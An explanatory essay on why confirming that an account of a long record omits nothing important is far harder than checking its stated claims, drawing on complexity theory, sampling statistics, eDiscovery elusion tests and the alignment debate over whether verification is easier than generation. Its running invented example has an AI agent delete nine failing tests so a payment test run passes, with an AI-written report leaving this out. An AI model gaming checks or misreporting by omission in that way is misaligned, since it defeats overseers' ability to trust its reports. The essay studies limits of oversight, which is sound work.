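# Why certifying that nothing important was omitted is harder than checking stated claims

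## Two kinds of claim in one report

A record is a full log of entries, such as the commands and messages of a group of computer programs, or the notes that doctors and nurses write during a hospital stay. An account is a short report about a record, for readers who don't have time to go through the record. Discharge summaries, audit reports and incident reports are accounts, and AI systems now draft some of them. Anyone who relies on an account needs its sentences to be true and needs it to include everything important. A reader can usually check a sentence by looking up one place in the record, but no single place can confirm that nothing important is missing.

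In an invented example, a company has a few hundred AI agents work on its payment software for a week. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Each step adds one entry to a log, which holds 1,000,000 entries by the end of the week. Instead of reading the log, the managers ask another AI system for a report, and it writes 40 claims, each with the number of the entry that supports it.

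### "There is" and "for every"

A claim that points to a particular entry is a stated claim. Its logical form is short:

> Entry i shows P.

Here i is the number of an entry, and P is the account's claim about that entry, for example that all 312 payment tests passed. The reader can determine whether the claim is true or false by reading entry i alone.

The claim that nothing important is missing is the coverage claim. With N for the number of entries, it has this form:

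> For every i from 1 to N: if entry i is important, the account reflects entry i.

Few accounts contain such a sentence. Readers supply it themselves when they assume that whatever the account leaves unmentioned did not matter.

Logicians distinguish "there is" statements from "for every" statements. A "there is" statement asserts that at least one thing of some kind exists, so a single example proves it. A "for every" statement is about all the members of a range, and a single example shows only that it holds for that member. A stated claim is a "there is" statement because it amounts to "there is an entry that shows P", with directions for finding the entry.

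The "if" in the coverage claim matters too. An entry in which an agent lists the files in a folder is presumably unimportant, and such an entry cannot break the claim, whether or not the account mentions it. Only an entry that is important and that the account does not reflect can do that. The denial of the coverage claim is therefore:

> There is an i from 1 to N such that entry i is important and the account does not reflect it.

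Such an entry is an omission. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part definition for summaries of hospital notes. Its program looks for sentences in the notes that are salient (they belong in the summary) but that the summary does not cover.

A coverage claim is false if the account leaves out even one important entry, so a single entry can refute the claim but can't confirm it. If a checker has read 999,999 of a million entries and found each of them either unimportant or reflected in the account, the last entry could still be an omission.

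The same asymmetry appears in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, which holds that no number of observations can verify a universal law but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he gave the refuting statement the form "There is an X at Y". A report that entry 639,870 is an omission has the same form. The comparison is limited because a law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, while a record has only N entries. A patient reader can therefore verify a coverage claim by going through the whole record, and the obstacle is the amount of work this takes.

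Checking the 40 stated claims takes 40 look-ups, while checking the coverage claim takes 1,000,000, or 25,000 times as many. At ten seconds per entry, one person could check the stated claims in under seven minutes but would need about 2,800 hours for the coverage claim, which is close to a year of eight-hour days, including weekends.

The count of look-ups probably understates the difference. To check a stated claim, the reader only has to decide whether the entry shows P. To check the coverage claim, the reader has to decide whether each entry is important and, if it is, whether any of the 40 claims reflects it. An account can reflect an entry without pointing to it (one sentence about the payment tests may cover the 312 entries that log them individually), so the reader has to compare each important entry with the whole account. An entry's importance can also depend on other entries. Lin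 and colleagues define the salience of a sentence as the probability that a clinician would include it given the entire record, because the surrounding notes can make the same sentence vital or trivial.

Some sentences that look like stated claims contain a coverage claim. "No agent opened the customer database" is a statement about all 1,000,000 entries. "The agents tried three times to reach an outside server" combines both kinds of claim, because three look-ups can confirm that there were at least three attempts but can't show whether there was a fourth. Words such as "only", "all", "never" and "the first" usually introduce a coverage claim too.

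### True in every sentence

Suppose that the account of the company's week contains these two claims:

> The agents ran the payment tests, and all 312 passed (entry 640,118). They then released the new version (entry 640,522).

A manager looks up both entries, finds that both claims are true, and concludes that the payment software works. But entry 639,870 shows that, shortly before the test run, one agent deleted nine tests that kept failing, and the account does not mention this. A third sentence about the deletion would reverse the manager's conclusion, even though the other two would still be true. Checking entries 640,118 and 640,522 more carefully would not have revealed the deletion. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about summaries in general: a checker can examine a false statement because it is on the page, while a missing fact "leaves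 no output span to verify".

Real summaries mislead in this way too. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which an AI system drafted discharge summaries for physicians in a 24-bed hospital unit. One draft correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A reader could easily assume that the oral antibiotics continued the earlier treatment. One physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk. Qualified people therefore disagreed about how much the omission mattered even when they knew the missing facts.

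### Which error researchers study

In research on AI-written text, the opposite error is called a hallucination, meaning a statement that is untrue or that the source does not support. Hallucinations have had far more attention than omissions. For a rough comparison in *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter searched the 2025 papers of two large conferences on language technology. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the counts were 64 and one. A copy of the field's paper archive from early 2024 gave a ratio of about five to one, which suggests that the imbalance has grown.

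Reiter calls this "a quick search", and it can support only a rough conclusion. It would miss papers that use the term "coverage" or "missing information" for the same problem. Still, 160 to one is a large gap to attribute to vocabulary alone.

The imbalance does not reflect how often each kind of error occurs, at least in medicine, where most of the counts come from. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) report that 10 physicians commenting on 147 AI-written chart summaries named 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes listed the assessment. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could take in only a few notes at a time, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. In the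 Stanford pilot, which ran in 2025, omissions were also the most common error. Physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Both studies counted only the omissions that a physician noticed.

Reiter suspects that omissions are neglected at least partly because they are hard to find. To find hallucinations, a checker splits the text into separate claims and tests each against the source. Lin and colleagues likewise say that omissions are difficult to check because there is no "fixed set of claims to verify". Automating the check does not remove the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers of clinical notes notice added or altered content far better than omissions.

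Omissions are easy to count once somebody has written down what the text should contain. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems' advice on 100 medical cases, for which specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions in advance. Errors of omission, where the advice lacked an action the patient needed, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These differ from gaps in a summary, but the method is instructive because the evaluators could check the advice against the specialists' list to see what was missing. The company in the example has no such list for its million entries, and somebody would have to read the entries to write one. Lin and colleagues note the same circularity in hospitals, where the clinician's summary that could serve as the list is the document the AI system was asked to produce.

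### Three questions inside the coverage claim

The coverage claim has three parts that can fail separately.

"The account reflects entry i" is a claim about the account and the record. Once the record is taken as it stands and the important entries are agreed on, a checker has to determine whether the account covers them all. Mathematics can help most with this part, because the account and the record are both fixed and the checker can consult both.

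The phrase "for every i from 1 to N" limits the claim to entries in the record. If an agent sent a message through a channel that nobody logged, the record has no entry for it. An account could then reflect every important entry and still leave out the worst event of the week. Whether the record covers what happened depends on how the log was made, so a reader cannot settle it by studying the account, or even by reading all million entries.

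Calling an entry "important" relies on an importance test, a rule or judgement that decides whether the entry had to be in the account. Some importance tests are mechanical, such as "every entry in which an agent deletes a file". Others depend on purpose, so a security officer and an accountant would pick different entries from the same log. Without an agreed test, even a counterexample may not settle whether the account left out something important. Shown entry 639,870, the account's writer can reply that the nine deleted tests were out of date and not worth mentioning. Popper met a similar difficulty in science. He held that an observation refutes a theory only once researchers have agreed to accept the observation, and he compared their decision to a jury's verdict.

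### Prover, verifier, query and witness

Computer scientists study how claims are checked between two parties. The prover argues for a claim, and the verifier, who has limited time, decides whether to accept it. In the example, the prover is the AI system that wrote the account, and the verifier is the managers or a program that works for them. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, stresses the "distrustful attitude" behind every such arrangement, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. A verifier can be distrustful without suspecting bad faith. The account is the same whether its author overlooked entry 639,870 or hid it, and a good procedure should catch both.

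A query reads one position of the record or of a proof supplied by the prover, and counting queries is a convenient way to measure the verifier's work. A witness is a short piece of evidence that settles a claim once somebody points it out. For the claim that some agent deleted a test, the verifier can use the number 639,870 to find the witness directly. The verifier does not need to know how the prover found it or how long the search took.

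If one look at an entry is enough to judge it, a verifier with no help beyond such pointers faces these costs:

| Claim | Queries to confirm it, if true | Queries to refute it, if false |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 640,118 shows P | 1 | 1 |
| Some entry shows P | 1, given the number of such an entry | 1,000,000 |
| The account reflects every important entry | 1,000,000 | 1, given the number of an omission |

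Two further terms from this field, completeness and soundness, can be confusing because they describe the checking procedure rather than the account being checked. A proof system has completeness if some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim of the relevant kind. It has soundness if no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. In everyday English, a "complete" account leaves nothing out, but a proof system can have perfect completeness even when the account being checked omits half of what happened. "Coverage" is therefore a safer word for how much an account includes.

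Any one omission is a witness against a false coverage claim, meaning a short piece of evidence that disproves it. The obvious evidence for a true coverage claim is the whole record, which is too long to serve as a witness when it has a million entries.

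## What reading part of the record can show

A reviewer who leaves even one entry unread cannot rule out that something important was omitted. A simplified version of the record lets us prove this and then calculate how much random sampling, an untrustworthy helper or a second reviewer can achieve.

The simplified record is a string of N bits, one for each entry in the original record. A bit is 1 if its entry is an omission and 0 otherwise, so the coverage claim is true only if every bit is 0. In the payment example, bit 639,870 is 1 because of the nine deleted tests. Each query reveals one bit, so the verifier does not have to judge whether the entry is an omission.

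### Proving that there is no 1

*Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) surveys ways to measure how many bits of a string are needed to answer a yes-or-no question about it. One measure is certificate complexity. A certificate for a string is a set of positions, together with the string's bits in them, such that every string with the same bits in those positions has the same answer. The string's certificate complexity is the number of positions in its smallest certificate.

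The coverage claim depends on whether the string contains a 1. If it does, a single position holding a 1 is enough to certify the answer "yes", whatever the other bits are. If it doesn't, the smallest certificate contains all N positions. A certificate covering only N − 1 positions, each with a 0, would fit both the string of N zeros and the string with a single 1 in the uncovered position. The answer is "no" for the first string and "yes" for the second, so the N − 1 positions do not force an answer.

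The definition assumes that someone has already picked the best positions to show, so neither a better search method nor a perfectly informed guide can reduce the million queries that a true coverage claim requires. A certificate has to remove all doubt, but a verifier might instead accept a small risk of error, and might also question a prover that has read the entire record.

### Why an untrusted prover does not help

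Suppose that a proof system for coverage claims allows the verifier q queries and any number of messages to and from the prover. Suppose also that it has perfect completeness, so the verifier always accepts when the record is clean and the prover is honest. Now compare a clean record, in which every bit is 0, with a flawed record that is identical except for one omission at a random place. A dishonest prover can nearly always persuade the verifier to accept the flawed record:

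1. The dishonest prover works out what an honest prover would send if the record were clean, and sends exactly that.
2. The verifier knows the same things at the start in both cases. If its random choices are also the same, so is its first message or query.
3. The answer to a query is the same too, unless the query hits the omission. Until that happens, the verifier has received exactly what it would have received for the clean record, so it makes the same next move. This holds even if the verifier chooses each query in the light of earlier answers.
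4. If no query hits the omission, the verifier reaches the same verdict as for the clean record, and accepts.
5. For the clean record, the verifier looks at no more than q positions. The place of the omission is random and unrelated to that choice, so the chance that it is one of those positions is at most q/N.

> Probability that the verifier notices the omission ≤ q/N

With N = 1,000,000 and q = 1,000, the verifier has at most a 0.1% chance of catching a false coverage claim. An even chance takes 500,000 queries. More rounds of questions, longer messages or faster computers make no difference, because none of them appears in the formula. Even under a looser standard, where the verifier must accept clean records with probability at least 2/3 and flawed ones with probability at most 1/3, it needs about 333,000 queries.

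Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use the same replay argument for a related problem, in which a company makes a statistical claim about its AI model, such as the share of answers that are harmful, and an auditor checks it with the company's help. They prove that the auditor needs on the order of 1/g queries to tell a tolerable error from one that is larger by g. Their theorem covers values of g down to 1/√N, or 1,000 entries when N is a million, so it doesn't cover a single omission. The replay argument still works in the same way when two records differ in only one place.

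The argument rests on several assumptions, and each suggests a way to do better. One is that the verifier has no information about the record in advance. A verifier that already held a fingerprint, a short value computed from the whole record, would start with different information in the two cases, because the clean and flawed records would almost surely have different fingerprints. Step 2 would then fail. An earlier commitment to the record has the same effect, and so does a trusted encoding that spreads every entry over many positions.

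The argument also assumes that an omission is visible only in its own entry, but real events often leave traces in other entries. A test run from the day before might list 321 tests instead of 312, and a reader who noticed the difference could work back to the deletion. If the omission shows in k entries, the limit rises to kq/N, so ten traces and 1,000 queries would give a chance of at most 1%. The chance can also fall below q/N, because a verifier may query the right entry without recognizing the omission. For example, the command that deleted the tests may look like routine tidying to someone who hasn't read the failed runs before it.

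Finally, the omission's location is random, so the verifier has no reason to look in one part of the record rather than another. Without that assumption, the result is only slightly weaker. For any method of choosing q queries, there is at least one place whose probability of not being queried is 1 − q/N or more, and an author who knew the method could put the omission there.

### What a clean sample certifies

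Reading part of the record can support a weaker claim, that omissions are rare. Let p be the share of entries that are omissions. A randomly chosen entry is clean with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen entries are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

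> e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a verifier reads 3,000 random entries and finds no omission, it can put the omission rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At ten seconds per entry, the reading takes a little over eight hours. The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no omissions.

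In a record of a million entries, however, a rate of 0.1% is 1,000 omissions. The sample would look the same in most cases if the record held a hundred omissions, or one. The work grows quickly as the number of omissions to rule out gets smaller:

| Omissions among 1,000,000 entries | Random entries to read for a 95% chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
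| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect an account that is careless throughout, but it will probably miss the omission of a single decisive event. The managers in the payment example would want to know about the nine deleted tests even if the other 999,999 entries showed no problems.

Whoever writes the account must not know in advance which entries will be sampled, or they could cover those carefully and neglect the rest. For audits of AI models on generated test data, Couteau and colleagues suggest choosing the test cases with a public random value, such as a lottery draw, that nobody can know until the model is fixed. The managers could similarly accept the finished account before they draw the entry numbers.

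A prover, here the company being audited, can reduce the work an auditor must do for some kinds of sampling. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations to estimate a rate to within g. In the simplest method that Couteau and colleagues describe, the company evaluates that many random cases and reports each result, and the auditor repeats only about 1/g cases, chosen at random. The company would have to misreport about a fraction g of the cases to shift the average by g, so the auditor is likely to recheck at least one false result. For g = 1%, the company evaluates on the order of 10,000 cases and the auditor on the order of 100.

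A prover no longer saves the verifier many queries when the claimed rate is zero. A verifier working alone needs only about 3/g queries to detect a rate of g, by the rule of three. The replay argument implies that a prover cannot reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

### Looking where omissions are likely

The limit of q/N treats all entries alike, but a verifier usually has some idea of where problems are likely to be. Suppose that 10,000 of the company's million entries log a deletion, a change of access rights or a message to an outside address. A uniform sample of 3,000 entries would contain only about 30 of these. Even if all 30 are clean, the rule of three still allows for up to 1,000 omissions in this group, a rate of 10%.

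The verifier could instead read 2,000 entries from the risky group and 1,000 from the rest. If both samples are clean, the risky group contains at most about 15 omissions and the remaining 990,000 entries at most about 2,970, each with 95% confidence. This raises the upper limit on total omissions but greatly lowers it for the kind the managers most want to know about. The chance of reading entry 639,870 rises from 0.3% to 20%.

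Sampling risky entries more heavily works only as well as the verifier's guess about which entries are risky. If the agent had emptied the nine test files instead of deleting them, the entries would have been classed as ordinary edits and sampled lightly. An author that knew how the entries were grouped could also report every deletion accurately and leave out important events of other kinds. The verifier therefore needs to sample some of the apparently harmless entries too, to find out whether the guess was right.

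All these figures also assume that the reviewer recognises an omission when it reads one. To test this, someone other than the reviewer can plant, say, 50 important entries in the reviewer's copy of the record, leaving the account and the original unchanged. If the reviewer flags 40 of them, its recall (the share of omissions it catches) is about 80%. With only 50 planted entries, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 67% to 89%.

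The recall estimate can then correct other figures. A reviewer with 80% recall that flags 24 real omissions has probably read about 30. If it reads 3,000 real entries and flags none, the upper limit on the omission rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, because it would miss one in five omissions even in entries it read. For a million entries, the limit is then 1,250 omissions instead of 1,000.

Planted entries have to be about as hard to recognise as real omissions, which is difficult to arrange. An invented deletion with an obviously suspicious file name would make the reviewer look better than it is. Another option is to remove a sentence from a copy of the account and see whether the reviewer notices that the account omits the entry the sentence described. This entry is real, but the account's author had already found it important, and entries the author overlooked may be harder for the reviewer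 to recognise too.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can estimate recall without planting anything by using capture-recapture, a method named after the way ecologists count animals. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies the method to disease reports, comparing independent sources to estimate how many cases none of them recorded. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to searches of the medical literature.

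Suppose that two reviewers go through the same record separately. One finds 30 omissions and the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The person with 24 found 18 of the other's 30, which suggests a recall of 60%. If 24 is 60% of all the omissions, there are 40:

> Estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different omissions, so the reviewers have apparently missed four of the estimated 40. The Belgian study uses a variant, Chapman's formula, which adds 1 to each count before the calculation and subtracts 1 at the end. Here it gives an estimated total of 39.8.

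Now suppose that the record contains another 20 omissions that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because they are in a file format that both skip. The reviewers still find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate remains 40 although the true total is 60. Together they have found 36 omissions, which they would believe is 90% of the total when it is 60%.

The error comes from assuming that the reviewers are independent, meaning that whether one finds an item has no bearing on whether the other does. If there are 60 omissions and the reviewers find 30 and 24 of them, they should have about 12 in common by chance. They have 18 in common because both could find only the same 40 visible omissions. Nobody could notice the excess without already knowing the total.

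Two copies of the same AI model probably share many blind spots, so agreement between them is weak evidence that little is missing. Reviewers with different training and tools are better, although some events may be hard for all of them to find. Planted entries can reveal a shared blind spot if someone thinks to plant the right kind. The estimate can also be too high when reviewers concentrate on different parts of the record, because their lists overlap less and the formula then gives a larger total.

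### The elusion test

Lawyers have had to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed, because reading millions of discarded documents to find out is impractical. In a United States lawsuit, each side must search its own files for documents relevant to the case, called responsive documents, and hand them over. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, notes that the federal rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, so the parties are left to argue about what counts as reasonable.

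The usual way to check for missed documents is to sample the discarded ones. A 2018 court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* gives the standard terms. The null set is the documents that a search leaves out or a reviewer rejects, and elusion is the share of them that are relevant. An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample. For an account of a record, the null set would be the entries that the account does not reflect, and the omissions would be the important entries among them.

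In an example from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, a search leaves 100,000 documents unreviewed. Lawyers read a random sample of 383 and find five that are responsive. With 95% confidence, between 0.4% and 3% of the unreviewed documents are responsive, so the search missed between 400 and 3,000. Larger samples are common. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some early work used 2,399 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". Even if a sample of that size contains no responsive documents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1,250 responsive documents per million.

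The elusion rate also has to be considered alongside the number of relevant documents the search found. Suppose the rate is 0.1% in a null set of a million documents, so the search missed 1,000 relevant ones. If it found 99,000, its recall is 99%, but if it found only 1,000, its recall is 50%. The lawyers Lee and Podolny therefore warn that an elusion rate that is reassuring in one case can indicate a poor search in another where relevant documents are rare.

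Some courts regard the test as routine. The law firm Sidley reports a decision in which a special master, a court-appointed official who handles particular disputes, called it "a standard quality assurance practice" that can help show that a search was reasonable. A study from June 2026 gives reason for doubt. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, 24 people worked with a program that learned from their decisions which documents to show them next. In the other, a generative AI tool reviewed the documents under one lawyer's supervision.

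The elusion test put the human team's recall, the share of responsive documents it found, at 100%. A legal expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how either review had classified them, and marked 73 as responsive. Of those 73, the team had found 64% and the AI tool 88%. Because 73 is a small number, the team's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 74%, still far below 100%.

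The test failed because it sampled only documents the program had never shown to anyone. When a team member read a responsive document and wrongly rejected it, the document was in neither the results nor the sample. The program also learned from the wrong decision. Keeling and co-authors attribute the 64% to this particular team and set-up, so it is not a typical figure for such reviews. Keeling presents the study in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools.

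Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, works out how large this effect could be in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his invented example, people have accepted 250,000 documents and rejected 750,000, and the program has left four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are responsive:

> Recall from the elusion test = 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

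Samples of the other two groups then show that 10% of the accepted documents are not responsive and that 40% of the rejected ones are. That leaves 225,000 correct finds and adds 300,000 missed documents:

> Recall from all three samples = 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Forrest chose these error rates to make his point, and 40% is very high for rejected documents. But he also cites measurements from a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues on 169,000 documents from a real case. In one instance, the elusion test gave a recall of 94%, while samples from all the groups gave 65%. The test overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in four other instances. Judges have begun to act on this criticism. In lawsuits over insulin prices and over assaults on Uber passengers, courts rejected proposals to rely on an elusion test alone and required samples from all three groups.

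Sampling every group still leaves the question of who judges the samples. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if those judgements are independent of the review. The Redgrave expert met that condition, but when the researchers showed him the AI tool's reasons for accepting documents he had rejected, he changed his mind about ten of them. Cameron concludes that the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or about 12%, but adds that no second expert checked whether the AI tool's reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

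Roitblat raises a different objection, that missing documents need not mean missing information. In *FOMO* (2021), he calculates that a search that finds 100,000 responsive documents with 80% recall has missed about 25,000, but most of these may repeat what the 100,000 already show. He had tested this idea in *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020) by using a statistical program to sort a set of relevant documents into 100 topics. Two search methods each found about 80% of the documents, and neither missed a topic entirely.

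The result is reassuring about events that leave many documents behind. But a program that divides a large collection into 100 topics finds subjects that many documents share, and a fact that appears in only one document is unlikely to get its own topic. The deletion recorded in entry 639,870 is such a fact, unless it left traces elsewhere in the log. An account could cover every topic in the company's record, including the payment tests, and still omit the deletion of nine of those tests.

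## Is verification easier than generation?

The managers in the payment example could not have written the software themselves, and they have no time to read a million log entries. Checking finished work usually takes less effort than producing it, so a popular argument holds that they can supervise the work anyway. The argument works well for an account's stated claims, but checking the coverage claim can take thousands of times as much effort as writing it.

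### Overseeing work by checking it

Applied to accounts, the argument has three steps:

1. Checking a proposed solution usually costs less than finding one.
2. Checking an AI system's account of its work is a task of this kind.
3. People can therefore oversee work that they could not have done themselves.

Step 1 clearly holds for many tasks. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, where the solver has to try many candidates but anyone can check a completed grid. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) adds differential equations. Finding a solution may take inspired guesswork, but checking it only requires substituting it into the equation. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding, mathematics and web search. A programmer can run AI-written code, a proof assistant (a program that checks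 formal proofs) can test AI-written mathematics, and a reader can click a link to see whether the page exists.

Jan Leike relied on the same idea when he worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposes that AI systems do most of the alignment research while people focus on evaluating the results. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls "a very general property that holds across many domains", and he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that this is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

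Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also hopes people can delegate such work. According to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Christiano has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". He does not think AI is safe by default, and writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

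Leike's most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is somewhat better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time.

Reviewers also see only the paper's account of a research project, so in 12 hours of review they mainly test its stated claims. If the authors ran ten experiments and reported only the three that worked, a reviewer could check those three carefully and never learn about the other seven.

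Several other examples have the same gap. Clicking on a link confirms that the page exists, but not that the search found the best page. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A few minutes of use can show that the common functions work, but not that the site never shows private messages to the wrong person, because that claim covers every request the site will ever handle.

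*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified. Its sample checklist has four items: the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. None is about missing information, although novelty is a different kind of "for every" claim, since it depends on everything written before.

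Wei and Leike both name exceptions. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Leike's examples are signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and encryption. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When such cases came up at a talk, Leike replied in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that what matters is whether the principle holds for the task of interest. For accounts, that depends on which claim the managers want to check.

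### Witnesses for "yes" and witnesses for "no"

Computer scientists have a precise version of the saying. They classify yes-or-no problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. If the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, they say that the work takes polynomial time, and they usually regard it as manageable. Three classes matter here:

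- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a witness that a verifier can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a witness.

Map colouring, an example in the Harvard lecture *Proofs and Computation* (2023), illustrates the difference between NP and coNP. Suppose somebody wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Any colouring that does this is a witness that it is possible. The verifier compares the colours on either side of each border, and any mistake involves just two regions.

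The claim that no suitable colouring exists is about every possible colouring, and a map with 48 regions has 3⁴⁸ of them, or about 8 × 10²². Some methods can rule out many colourings at once, but nobody knows of a type of short witness that works for every map that cannot be coloured with three colours. Most computer scientists believe none exists, which would mean that NP and coNP are different classes.

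They also believe that P and NP differ, meaning that for some problems a witness is easy to check while the answer is hard to find. No one has proved this either. Leike cites the belief as formal support for the saying.

The coverage claim resembles a coNP problem, because a single omission refutes it but nothing equally short obviously confirms it. Its "for every" form doesn't rule out a short proof, though, because some universal claims have one. A number is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it. For a 100-digit number, trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take up to 10⁵⁰ divisions. Yet MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) notes that primality has been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, and that three computer scientists in India showed in 2002 that it is also in P.

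The witness from the 1970s works as follows for the number 101. The prover supplies the number 2 and the factorisation 100 = 2² × 5². The verifier computes three remainders after division by 101:

> 2¹⁰⁰ leaves 1, 2⁵⁰ leaves 100, and 2²⁰ leaves 95

When divided by 101, the powers of 2 first leave the remainder 1 at an exponent that divides 100. If that exponent were smaller than 100, it would divide 50 or 20, so 2⁵⁰ or 2²⁰ would also leave 1. Neither does, so the first 100 powers leave 100 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 100. If one of these numbers other than 1 divided 101, it would also divide a power of 2, which is impossible because 101 is odd. The calculations for 2¹⁰⁰, 2⁵⁰ and 2²⁰ therefore rule out every possible divisor between 1 and 101. For larger numbers, the prover also has to show in the same way that the factors it supplies are prime, but the witness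 stays short.

Such a shortcut exists because strict rules relate numbers to one another, so a few facts about some of them determine facts about all the rest. But each bit in the simplified record of zeros and ones can take either value regardless of the others, so the shortest certificate for a clean record contains all N positions.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the saying appeals to people because they draw on a biased set of examples. People who think about P and NP are thinking about problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. In his view, they have learned only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". For other problems, verification can be harder than generation.

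His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish instead of running for ever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word and stops will do. But no verification method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Running the program can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. "This program halts" is a "there is" claim, since it means that there is a step at which the program stops. Its witness can be longer than any limit set in advance, so the example differs from an account of a record, which always has exactly N entries to check.

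Commenters on the post suggest closer matches. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to recognise that it has exactly two prime factors. Another commenter describes the claim that a plan contains no hidden message as "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Even if the plan is innocent, showing it to the verifier does not make that easy to confirm. Likewise, managers who have both the account and the log still can't see that nothing is missing.

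### Sending the work back

One commenter replies that Wentworth's example matters little for delegation, because a customer can reject work that is hard to check. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that may be 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that does not obviously halt.

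This answers the halting example, because the programmer can choose among countless programs, many of which are easy to check. For instance, a program without loops or recursive calls (where part of the program runs itself again) cannot run forever. The author of an account can rewrite it but can't choose a different record. If the managers send the report back ten times, they will have ten reports on the same million entries. Clearer wording would help them decide whether a report reflects a given entry, but they would still have to look at each entry.

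Reviewers also need some sign that something is wrong before they send work back. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* divides hard-to-check outputs into two kinds. Some leave the reviewer unsure, and the reviewer can then ask for an explanation. Others contain a problem that the reviewer has missed while feeling sure about the output. The report on the payment software is of the second kind. Both of its claims about the tests are true and easy to confirm, so the managers see no reason to reject it.

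Others object that verification can be hard and still be easier than generation. Wentworth says that if he researched any ordinary object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he would have paid to avoid. He never noticed them because he didn't know what to look for. The objectors reply that these flaws count against the saying only if building a better refrigerator is easier than finding the flaws in this one. They are right about the refrigerator, since a buyer who can't detect a noisy compressor is even less able to build a quiet one.

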